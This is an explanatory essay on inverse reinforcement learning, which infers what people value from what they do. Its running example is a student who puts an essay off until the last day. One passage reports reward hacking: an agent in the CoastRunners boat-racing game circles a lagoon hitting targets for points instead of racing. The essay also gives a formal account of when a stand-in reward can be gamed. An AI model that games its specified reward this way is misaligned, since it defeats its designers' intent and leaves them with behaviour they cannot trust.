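# Learning what people value from what they do, and the risk of mistaking procrastination for a preference

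## Demonstrations, rewards and an essay written the night before

Learning preferences from behaviour is a part of machine learning in which a program works out what people want from records of what they do. Simple versions are in daily use. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of social networking sites, which use a person's past behaviour to select the stories and advertisements she sees. Researchers in AI safety are interested in AI systems that act for someone over months or years. Such a system needs some idea of her goals, which she may be unable to write down. Much of what people care about is *tacit*, meaning that they act on it or recognise it but cannot state it as a rule. For example, someone who dresses well could not write down the rule she follows, but her wardrobe is good evidence of it.

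People's behaviour reflects their lapses as well as their wishes. A student who starts every essay the night before the deadline may love the pressure, or she may hate it but put the work off anyway. Someone who saw only when she worked could not easily tell which.

### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. For a robot that tidies kitchens, it might assign 10 to a clean floor and minus 50 to a broken bowl. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. For example, if a bowl is near the edge of the table, the robot moves it before wiping. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function by hand, which is called *reward specification*, and the machine searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

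*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, starts from *demonstrations*, which are records of a person doing a task, and infers the reward function that would account for them. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from purchases. *Imitation* starts from the same records but copies the behaviour without inferring its purpose. The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose the demonstrations are a commuter's drives to work, all over the same bridge, and one morning the bridge is shut. An imitation system has no other route to copy, but an IRL system that has worked out how she trades time against heavy traffic can plan one.

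Some engineers use IRL only to improve imitation. In that case, it is not very important whether the inferred reward matches the person's real aims, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The match is essential when the purpose is to find out what she wants.

### The inference, stated exactly

Skalse and Abate use the standard mathematical setting, a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The reward function R gives a number to every such step. The value of a whole course of action is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. The learner observes the person's policy π but not her R. To get from one to the other it needs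 a *model of the person*, f, which is an assumption about how a reward function turns into behaviour, errors included. The problem is then:

given π and f, find a reward function R such that f(R) = π.

In practice the learner has a few demonstrations and not a whole policy. Evans and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of probability. The learner starts with a prior, P(R), which is a judgement of how plausible each reward function is before any evidence comes in, and then weighs each one by how likely it makes the observed actions:

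P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R).

The model of the person is part of the term P(actions | R), so the same actions can support a different reward function if the model changes.

The true reward function is often not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single it out. For instance, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Another problem is *misspecification*, which means that the model of the person is wrong in some respect.

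The simplest model of the person is perfection: she always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Since nobody does, many IRL algorithms assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options more often and make random errors that become rarer as they become costlier. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The probability that she takes action a is

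P(a | s) = exp(α·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α·Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to her in that state. The parameter α sets how reliably she picks the better option. (Skalse and Abate write it as β, but β has another job below.) At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows towards infinity she approaches perfection. If two options lie one unit apart, she takes the better one about 73% of the time at α = 1 and about 95% of the time at α = 3. Keep α at 1 and widen the gap to five units, and she errs less than once in a hundred choices.

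Skalse and Abate also count *maximum causal entropy* as a standard model. In it, the person gets a bonus for leaving her behaviour as random as possible. This roughly captures a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes badly if she misses one connection.

A *naive learner* is an IRL system that assumes the person acts optimally, apart from random slips at most. But human errors tend to be systematic. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. It would be silly to infer that she preferred to lose sleep working toward a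 deadline she would miss. She misjudged how long the work would take. The student with the essay makes a different kind of mistake, if it is a mistake at all, and it needs its own definition.

### Procrastination and present bias

*The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007), a review of the psychological research, counts a delay as procrastination only if the person chose to delay, had intended to do the task, and expected to end up worse off for delaying. Without the condition about intention, everybody would be procrastinating on thousands of possible tasks at once. The expectation of being worse off is what makes the delay irrational. The estimates Steel collects suggest that 80% to 95% of college students procrastinate, that almost half do so consistently and problematically, and that procrastination chronically affects 15% to 20% of adults. A system that learned from students' working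 habits would therefore have a lot of procrastination in its data.

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, argue that Steel's definition leaves out some troublesome delays. A student can plan from the outset to start too late and then keep to the plan, or can lose weeks by never settling on a time. They examined the records of 173 psychology students who had a 16-week semester in which to take part in seven hours of experiments, and grouped the students by eight patterns of work, which included finishing early, working steadily and leaving nearly everything until the deadline. The essay example below concerns delay as Steel defines it, in which a person means to act earlier and then does not.

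Economists have a compact model of how that happens. It rests on *present bias*, which is the habit of giving extra weight to costs and rewards that fall now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), write a person's view of her own future, as it looks to her at time t, as

U(t) = u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …],

where u(t) is how well or badly things go for her in period t. The factor δ is ordinary patience, and it shrinks each period a little more than the one before. The factor β applies once, to everything that is not now. If β is 1, she has no present bias. If β is one half (and δ is 1, which keeps the sums simple), an hour of tedium today weighs as much as two hours of tedium on any later day, whether that day is tomorrow or in June.

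This is enough to produce *time inconsistency*, where a person makes a plan and then prefers to abandon it merely because time has passed. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. On February 1, they suppose, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. Both dates are in the future, so with β at one half the hours count as 3.5 and 4. When April 1 arrives, the seven hours count in full and the eight still count as 4, so the person puts the job off. O'Donoghue and Rabin offer this as everyday observation, not as an experimental result. Evans and colleagues use a smoother curve, *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives an event at delay d a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how steeply the weight falls. It produces the same kind of reversal.

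A present-biased person's behavior depends on whether she foresees her bias. An *aware procrastinator* expects to be present-biased in the future and plans around it. An *unaware procrastinator* believes that from tomorrow she will stick to whatever plan looks best to her today. Economists call these two types "sophisticated" and "naive", but this use of "naive" is unrelated to the naive learner. Real people seem to be a bit of both. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only someone who distrusts her future self would join a Christmas savings club or check into an alcohol clinic, and that people keep giving in to tempting food while predicting that they will resist it tomorrow.

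### Four days and one essay

In the standard example, from O'Donoghue and Rabin, somebody must write a report for work on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film, and the films get better each week. Sarver (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, keeps the numbers but suggests a term paper instead, with time becoming more valuable as the deadline nears. Suppose, similarly, that a student must write an essay on day 1, 2, 3 or 4. The burden of writing it is 3, 5, 8 or 13 units, respectively, and she bears it on the day she writes. Her mark arrives after the deadline and is the same whichever day she chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison between days.

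A time-consistent student (β = 1) compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 as they stand. She writes on day 1.

When β is one half, the unaware procrastinator halves all future costs. On day 1, writing immediately has a cost of 3, while the costs on the later days look like 2.5, 4 and 6.5. Day 2 looks best, so she waits and sincerely plans to write then. On day 2, writing immediately has a cost of 5, while day 3 looks like 4, so she waits again. On day 3, the choice is between 8 now and 13 the next day, which she halves to 6.5. She waits one last time and writes on day 4, at the full cost of 13.

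The aware procrastinator has the same β, but she reasons backwards from the deadline. She knows that on day 3 she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the essay off. Waiting on day 2 therefore means writing on day 4, and since 5 is less than 6.5, she would write on day 2. On day 1 she can count on this, and since half of 5 is 2.5, which is less than 3, she waits and writes the essay on day 2.

| Day | Cost of writing today | If the unaware student waits, she expects to write on | If the aware student waits, she expects to write on |
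|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | day 2, felt as 2.5: she waits | day 2, felt as 2.5: she waits |
| 2 | 5 | day 3, felt as 4: she waits | day 4, felt as 6.5: she writes |
| 3 | 8 | day 4, felt as 6.5: she waits | day 4, felt as 6.5: she would wait |
| 4 | 13 | no choice left: she writes | no choice left: she would write |

Both students are worse off for waiting if we judge by undiscounted effort, as O'Donoghue and Rabin think we usually should. The aware student loses 2 units by waiting one day, and the unaware student loses 10. On day 1 the unaware student expected to lose far less. Waiting seemed worthwhile only because she believed she would write the essay on day 2, with an effort of 5 instead of 3.

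People between the two extremes are less predictable than one might guess. *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), by the same two economists, introduces a person who knows she has a present bias but underestimates it, and Sarver works out the four-day example for her. Her true β is still one half. If she believes it will be 0.625 or higher in future, she writes on day 4, like the wholly unaware student. If she believes it will be below about 0.615, she writes on day 2. If her belief falls between those values, she writes on day 1, because she expects that on day 2 she would put the essay off to day 3, and writing on day 3 feels like a 4 to her now, which is worse than the 3 of writing today.

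### What the naive learner infers

Let a naive learner watch the unaware student. To make things easy for it, suppose it already knows the effort costs and has to learn only how much she values finishing on each day. Call these values r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. The learner assumes that she picked the day with the greatest value net of effort, and she picked day 4. So it must have

r₄ − 13 ≥ r₁ − 3, which means that r₄ is at least 10 more than r₁.

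The same comparison with day 2 puts r₄ at least 8 above r₂, and with day 3 at least 5 above r₃. The true differences are all zero, since the mark is the same every day. But a learner that assumes the student chose optimally cannot use the true values, because they make day 4 the worst of the four options. It has to credit finishing on day 4 with an extra 10 units or more, over three times the effort of writing the essay on day 1. It therefore concludes that the last-minute rush is worth having. An extra 50 units would fit what the student did equally well.

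A learner that allowed for random slips could attribute some of the delay to chance, and one that modeled present bias could explain all of it without assuming that the student places extra value on finishing on day 4. The naive learner's conclusion comes at least as much from its assumption about the student as from what she did. If it observed the aware student, it would infer that finishing on day 2 is worth at least 2 units more than finishing on day 1, but it could explain the time-consistent student's behavior without any bonus for lateness. The learner therefore reaches three different conclusions about what the students want, even though all three have the same long-run preferences.

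Suppose an assistant that manages the unaware student's calendar acts on the inferred reward. Over the same four days, it schedules the essay for the fourth and fills the first three with other things. She does this anyway, so the problem may go unnoticed. Now suppose the assistant gets good enough at finding sources and tidying drafts to cut her effort to 1 unit on any day. Any day would then suit her real preferences equally well, but the assistant still waits until day 4, because the 10 units it attached to finishing late do not depend on effort. If she asks it the evening before day 1 to lock her phone so that she writes in the morning, the inferred reward gives it no reason to help, because finishing on day 1 can at best tie with finishing on day 4. Yet by her own long-run reckoning, locking the phone would have saved her 10 units of effort.

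Researchers draw different lessons from cases like this. Many still prefer demonstrations to a reward function written by hand, which can go wrong in other ways. Some think people mostly do what is best for them, so a learner should infer their values almost directly from their behaviour and treat the exceptions as noise. Others want to build human error into the model of the person or learn it from data. Some would have the system ask the student what she wants as well as watch her.

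## The case for showing an AI what to do instead of specifying a reward

Learning from behaviour can go wrong, as in the example of the student with the essay, but so can a reward function written by hand, even for a task as simple as a boat race.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on the game's score, which they had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

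Experts often make mistakes even when they write a reward for the task, rather than borrowing a game's score as those researchers did. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Even here, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. One reason was that they scored each situation by how good it seemed in itself, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time.

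For example, suppose an expert gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends fed, 0.9 for each step hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for each step hungry and thirsty. The order is sensible, but suppose the food is three squares from the water. An agent that reaches the food can expect to eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, which gains it a total of about 1 over standing by the water. It then has to walk three squares back, hungry and thirsty, and loses about 0.9 per step, or 2.7 in total, compared with having stayed. So the best policy under this reward is to stand next to the water and never eat. A person steering the agent with the arrow keys could have shown it the right routine in a minute.

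There is also a theoretical reason to expect such failures. A stand-in reward is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the stand-in score while lowering the true one. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, if the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, then a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. If the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, some of these stand-ins are not hackable. Inferred rewards are stand-ins too, so this result doesn't by itself favour demonstrations. OpenAI's simpler argument for demonstrations was that nearly all humans try to finish the race, so a system that learned from human play would too. It offered this as a direction for research and reported no test of it.

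### Knowing how without being able to say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples is that we can pick out a familiar face from thousands without being able to say how. Skills are often like this. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

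Driving is the standard example in machine learning of a task that is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a highway driver balances: a safe following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A written reward has to put exact weights on all of these, including how many metres of following distance are worth one lane change. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write the reward. They add that the goal may be easy to state in English, as "personal happiness" for example, but that doesn't give a programmer the number needed for every situation on the road. Someone teaching a teenager to drive also demonstrates instead of writing a reward function.

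A driver can at least list the considerations, even if she can't weigh them, but a writer often can't even list them. Friends may recognise her emails at once, and she may name a few of her habits, such as short paragraphs and no exclamation marks, but a stranger who followed those rules would still not sound like her. This matters in practice because classic IRL methods start from a list of considerations that an engineer supplies and learn only the weights.

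### From behaviour back to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that observed behaviour is optimal and work out every reward function that would make it so. For example, a library has a noisy room and a quiet room. At each step a reader can stay where she is or move to the other room, and her reward depends only on which room she is in. She always leaves the noisy room and never leaves the quiet one.

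If γ is her discount factor, the value of being in the quiet room is R(quiet)/(1 − γ), because she collects the same reward at every step from then on. The value of being in the noisy room is R(noisy) + γ·R(quiet)/(1 − γ), because she spends one step there and then moves. Her behaviour is optimal only if the quiet room has at least as high a value as the noisy one, and this simplifies to

R(quiet) ≥ R(noisy).

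Nothing else follows from what she does, however long the learner watches.

The general condition makes the same comparison for every state and every action. Let P_π be a table of the probabilities with which the observed policy leads from each state to each other state, and let P_a be the same table for an alternative action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

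where I is the identity matrix and the inequality holds for each state separately. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the person carries on as she does now. Multiplying it by P_a gives the average value of the places that action a leads to. So the condition means that in no state would a different action take her somewhere better. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it in lecture slides directly from the definition of an optimal policy.

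Any reward function that gives every state the same number, including zero, meets this condition. Each row of a probability table sums to 1, so if all states have equal value, every action leads to the same average value and the left-hand side is zero. Less trivially, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and Booth and colleagues mention that adding certain bonuses does too. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call IRL an ill-posed problem because of these ambiguities.

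The usual remedy, covered in the Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a second objective for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. One option is to prefer the reward under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rules out constant rewards, whose margin is zero. If rewards in the library have to lie between 0 and 1, this method gives 1 to the quiet room and 0 to the noisy one. But the engineer chose to prefer wide margins. The reader may like the quiet room only a little better, since 0.51 and 0.49 would explain her behaviour just as well.

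Assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational helps more. Someone with a constant reward would then wander between the rooms at random, so a reader who reliably goes to the quiet one can't be indifferent. If she slipped and stayed in the noisy room one time in four, she would presumably mind it less than someone who never did. The learner still needs to assume how error-prone she is, because a careful person with a weak preference can slip as often as a careless person with a strong one.

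### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way to make use of demonstrations without settling which reward is the true one. The engineer first lists *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation with values between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or whether it has just hit another car. The true reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. If μ(π) is the list of discounted feature totals that a policy π produces on average, the value of the policy is simply

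w·μ(π).

Suppose a driver spends 60% of her time in the right lane and never hits anyone. A policy with the same averages earns the same reward as she does, whether she cares a lot about the right lane or not at all. If the policy's averages are only within a distance ε of hers, and the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, its total reward is within ε of hers.

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

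1. Estimate the demonstrator's averages from the recordings, and compute the averages of some arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no larger than ε.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

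At the end, an engineer can inspect the collection and pick a policy. Or the program can draw a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the overall averages as close as possible to the demonstrator's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares step 2 to training a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from every policy found so far. Step 4 then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the demonstrator's.

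Abbeel and Ng first tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, of which only a few carried any reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared IRL with a program that copied the expert's action on any square she had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, but copying needed far more. The copying program needed an example of her action on each of 16,384 squares, whereas IRL had only 64 weights to learn.

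For the second test, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. In the "nice" style, he avoided collisions and favoured the right lane. In the "nasty" style, he hit as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, Abbeel and Ng found that the learned policies reproduced all five styles. In the nice style, the car was in the right lane 60% of the time, both when he drove and when the learned policy did. Although the researchers had not specified whether collisions were good or bad, the program inferred a weight on collisions of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one.

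Two minutes of demonstration is much less than the theory would suggest. The number of demonstrations Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient depends on the number of features, not the size of the world. With the 15 features of the driving task, it would take about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible reward. The driving styles had no written reward, so there was no score to measure how close the learned policies came to the demonstrator's performance.

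The algorithm also doesn't need to recover the driver's true reward, as one of the five styles shows. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, so he crashed into the ones in front of him. The inferred reward put a weight of 0.81 on the middle lane and 0.009 on collisions. Taken literally, the positive weight on collisions means that he very slightly liked crashing. The policy still drives like him, so the error matters only if the goal is to learn what he valued.

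The other weak point is the list of features. If the true reward depends on something missing from the list, the policy can fall short, and the more that feature matters, the larger the possible shortfall. Later researchers tried to automate the list. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) built a method for constructing features and demonstrated the resulting policies on a stretch of simulated highway not used in training.

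### The Stanford helicopters

An early example came from Stanford, where Abbeel, Coates and colleagues taught radio-controlled helicopters to fly aerobatics. Their 2006 paper, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, reported the first flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel flown by a computer on a real helicopter. The researchers used a human pilot's flights to help find a reward function and a model of how the helicopter responds to the controls, but they still specified its intended path by hand. The helicopter flew funnels at an expert's level, and flips and rolls at a novice's. Hand-written paths failed completely for a manoeuvre called the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum.

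In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng also derived the target path from demonstrations. Their pilot, Garett Oku, flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they typically kept the best five flights. None was perfect, but the flaws differed from flight to flight, so the program treated each recording as a noisy copy of the path Oku intended to fly. It estimated that path, lined up the recordings with it in time, and repeated the two steps until the estimates settled. Simply averaging the recordings would not have worked, because Oku flew at a slightly different pace each time and the average of several flyable paths may be a path that no helicopter can follow. The researchers also supplied advice of the kind a novice pilot gets, for example that a good flip stays in one place. The controller then used a reward function that penalised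 distance from the inferred path.

This time the helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. In rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 for the earlier controller. It also landed safely with its engine off in all 25 trials. Teaching it a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. Oku agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

The helicopters are better evidence for demonstrations in general than for IRL, because the program learned a path and the researchers themselves chose the reward for following it. Surpassing the pilot also depended on him making different mistakes each time, so that five flights together revealed what he was trying to do. A student who starts every essay the night before repeats the same mistake, if it is a mistake, so more examples of her work would only make the late start look more intentional.

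### Learning a writer's voice

Matters of taste may be where demonstrations have most to offer, because a person is the authority on her own style even when she can describe very little of it. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tested whether a few samples of someone's writing could teach a language model to write like her. Nobody has to list any features for their method, which they call DITTO. It has three steps:

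1. Train the model briefly on the samples.
2. Have the model write its own responses to the same prompts.
3. Adjust the model so that the person's text becomes more likely and its own responses less likely, then return to step 2 with fresh responses.

Some of the training also treats responses from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier ones. A handful of samples can therefore produce many comparisons without the person judging any of them.

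DITTO assumes that the writer's samples are better, by her own standard, than anything the model writes. Shaikh and colleagues define the demonstrator as someone who maximises her reward, which makes DITTO a naive learner. The assumption seems fairly safe for a writer's voice, but the model would also pick up her verbal tics, including any she is trying to lose.

The first experiment used seven texts from each of 20 authors, ten of whom had written emails and blog posts and ten news articles. GPT-4 compared pairs of outputs and picked the one closer to a text by the same author that the researchers had held back from training. In the second experiment, 16 people each wrote four sample emails, two for each of two tasks, and then compared outputs on two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO and the two other training methods in the table below used Mistral 7B, a much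 smaller model than GPT-4. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary training on the samples | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN, an earlier self-training method | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
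| GPT-4 with instructions the user wrote | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no samples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

The user study is the most relevant to tacit knowledge because participants could write and revise their own instructions for GPT-4. Many were PhD students with prompting experience, yet DITTO still did much better than GPT-4 with their instructions. But the two differed in model and training as well as in the kind of evidence they were given. A cleaner comparison is between GPT-4 with samples and GPT-4 with written instructions, where showing beat telling by less than five percentage points. Most of DITTO's lead therefore seems to come from how it uses the samples. On emails and blog posts, its lead over GPT-4 with samples was not statistically significant. Shaikh and colleagues also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may be better at picking up a style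 from a prompt.

Performance rose quickly over the first three samples and then levelled off. But after training on someone's prose, the models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers fixed this by switching off the personal training for other kinds of task.

### The critic who cannot paint

A demonstration can show only what the person is able to do. An art critic may be an excellent judge of paintings but a terrible painter, and a program that studied her own paintings would learn mostly about her lack of skill. Similarly, if someone has good taste in furniture but very little money, her living room is poor evidence of how she would like it to look.

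Demonstrations can be made to require less skill. Participants in the user study could start from a draft by GPT-4, and on average they changed nearly half of it. Editing a speech often takes less skill than writing one. Demonstrating part of a task may also be enough if someone else can supply the rest. The helicopter learned chaos, a manoeuvre in which it flips repeatedly while spinning at high speed, from demonstrations of ordinary flips. The researchers redesigned the controller so that it could ignore which way the nose was pointing, and set the spin themselves at 320 degrees per second.

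This doesn't help the critic much. She could retouch other people's paintings, but she would show her taste best by choosing between them, which would provide comparisons rather than demonstrations. But in Shaikh and colleagues' study, training on one author's judgements of 500 pairs of outputs still did not match DITTO with four demonstrations.

### What a reward adds to imitation

Abbeel and Ng give the standard reason for going beyond imitation: a reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The commuter's closed bridge and the grid squares the expert never visited are both examples of new situations to which a reward function can transfer.

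A learner could also do better than its teacher. Suppose someone books flights by checking three websites and taking the cheapest ticket. An imitator would check the same three, but a system that had worked out that she wants a low price could check three hundred and perhaps find a cheaper ticket.

Feature matching doesn't produce a system that exceeds the demonstrator, because a policy with the same feature averages as hers earns the same reward. To exceed her, the system has to pursue the inferred reward further than she did, and then it matters a great deal whether that reward is right. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO exceeds the demonstrator under a condition that is easier to meet when her samples fall well short of the best possible text and the trained model is close to it. Their experiments compared DITTO with other methods but didn't test whether its emails were better than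 the participants' own. The proof is also in some tension with their starting assumption that the demonstrator already does as well as possible by her own standard, since nobody could then exceed her by that standard.

A learner can therefore improve on a person only where she falls short of what she wants, and only if it recognises that she has. This is easy with the flights, because a preference for low prices explains her choices well and she obviously didn't check every website. With the essay, a naive learner concludes that day 4 is the best day to write, so it has nothing to improve.

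## The view that people mostly do what is best for them

Some people would dispute that the naive learner was wrong about the essay. The student knew her own circumstances better than any observer did, and she chose the last of the four days available to her. A long tradition in economics treats such a choice as the best evidence of what a person wants, and standard IRL does much the same.

### Preferences revealed by choice

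In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based on what people buy, with no assumptions about how much satisfaction they get from it. Suppose a woman has £6 for lunch and can afford either the soup or the sandwich. If she buys the soup, she has *revealed* a preference for it. If she buys the sandwich next week because the soup now costs £7, we learn nothing new. But if she buys the sandwich when she could still have afforded the soup, no fixed order of preference explains both choices, unless she doesn't care which she has.

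So the theory can be tested, but only for whether a person's choices are consistent. Someone who writes ten essays in a row, each on the last possible day, passes the test.

An observer has good reasons to be slow to call a choice a mistake. The student knows how tired she is and what else she has to do this week, and an observer usually doesn't. A learner that can dismiss any choice as a lapse could also attribute almost any values to her, including the ones its designers would like her to have.

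### Missed turns

Standard IRL treats people's choices as evidence of what they value, but allows for mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person is trying to maximise her total reward, and that what she does in a given situation doesn't change over time. Her choices follow the Boltzmann-rational formula, but here α stands for the learner's confidence in her ability to pick good actions. The learner assigns probabilities to possible reward functions, as Evans and colleagues' learner does, and treats each action as a separate piece of evidence.

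This works well for missed turns. Suppose a commuter prefers either the bypass or the old road, and takes her favourite nine times out of ten. Over ten trips, she takes the bypass nine times and the old road once, because she misses the turning. Each trip on the bypass multiplies the odds that she prefers it by nine, and the missed turn divides them by nine. A learner that starts at even odds ends at 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one, in favour of the bypass, despite the missed turn.

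Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with two kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was still learning the task, and the other planned slightly less far ahead than it should have. For both, the method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes perfect choices. So it can handle a little systematic short-sightedness better than a method that allows for no errors.

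Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to whole routes instead of single turns. If f(route) lists a route's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and w lists their weights, then

P(route) = exp(w·f(route)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of all the ways to spread probability over routes while matching the driver's average features, this one adds no further preference between them. Equally good routes are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

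The predicted probability of each route depends on whether errors apply to individual turns or to whole routes. Suppose three routes to the airport are equally good, but two of them start along the same road. There are then only two roads out, so a driver who chooses at random at each junction takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In Ziebart and colleagues' model, which applies errors to whole routes, each route has a probability of one third.

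They tried the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They assumed that the drivers efficiently traded off time, safety, stress, fuel and other costs. The program learned weights for 22 features from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations. On average, its predictions matched 79% of the distance the drivers covered. A version with errors at each junction matched about 77%, and predicting the fastest route matched 72%.

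Taxi drivers suit this approach because they make similar choices many times a day and soon find out when a road is slow. But the researchers measured only how well the program predicted routes. They had no separate record of what the drivers cared about, so they couldn't check whether the weights were right.

### Ten late essays

Random error can explain the commuter's missed turn because the commuter usually gets it right. It doesn't explain the student's delay, because she never chooses the best day if we judge by effort. Writing the essay takes 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of effort on days 1 to 4 respectively, and she always writes it on day 4.

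Suppose the learner tries to explain this without assuming that she likes being late. It applies Ziebart and colleagues' formula to the four days, with the rewards multiplied by α. With α at 1, she would pick day 4 about once in 25,000 essays. With α at 0.1, she would pick it 13% of the time. At α = 0, she would choose a day at random and pick day 4 a quarter of the time. This is the highest figure any setting gives, because day 4 is the worst option and the formula never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. The probability of ten late essays in a row is therefore at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If she instead tossed a coin each day to decide whether to write or wait, she would reach day 4 one time in eight, and the probability of ten late essays in a row would be about one in a billion.

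Suppose instead that finishing on day 4 is worth an extra 15 units to her. With α at 1, she would choose day 4 99% of the time. Each late essay multiplies the odds of this explanation over random choice by almost four. The table shows the effect on a learner that starts with odds of a thousand to one against this explanation.

| Late essays in a row | Probability if she picks days at random | Learner's odds that she likes finishing late |
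|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 to 252 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 to 16 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about even |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | about 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 970 to 1 |

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner unsure of the reward function should act on the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probability. After five late essays, the average bonus for day 4 is about 7.5 units, which is less than the 10 units of extra effort, so a calendar assistant would still schedule the next essay for day 1. After the sixth, the average bonus is about 12 units, so the assistant switches to day 4.

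More data helped with the commuter, but with the student it makes the learner more confident that she likes being late. Assuming that she more reliably does what is best for her only speeds this up. If α is fixed at 1, a single late essay moves the learner's odds from a thousand to one against her liking lateness to about 25 to one in favour.

### Good reasons to wait

Someone who trusts people's choices can reply that the learner may have misjudged the downsides of writing on a given day. Perhaps day 1 was a terrible day to write. This is a better reply than attributing the delay to random error.

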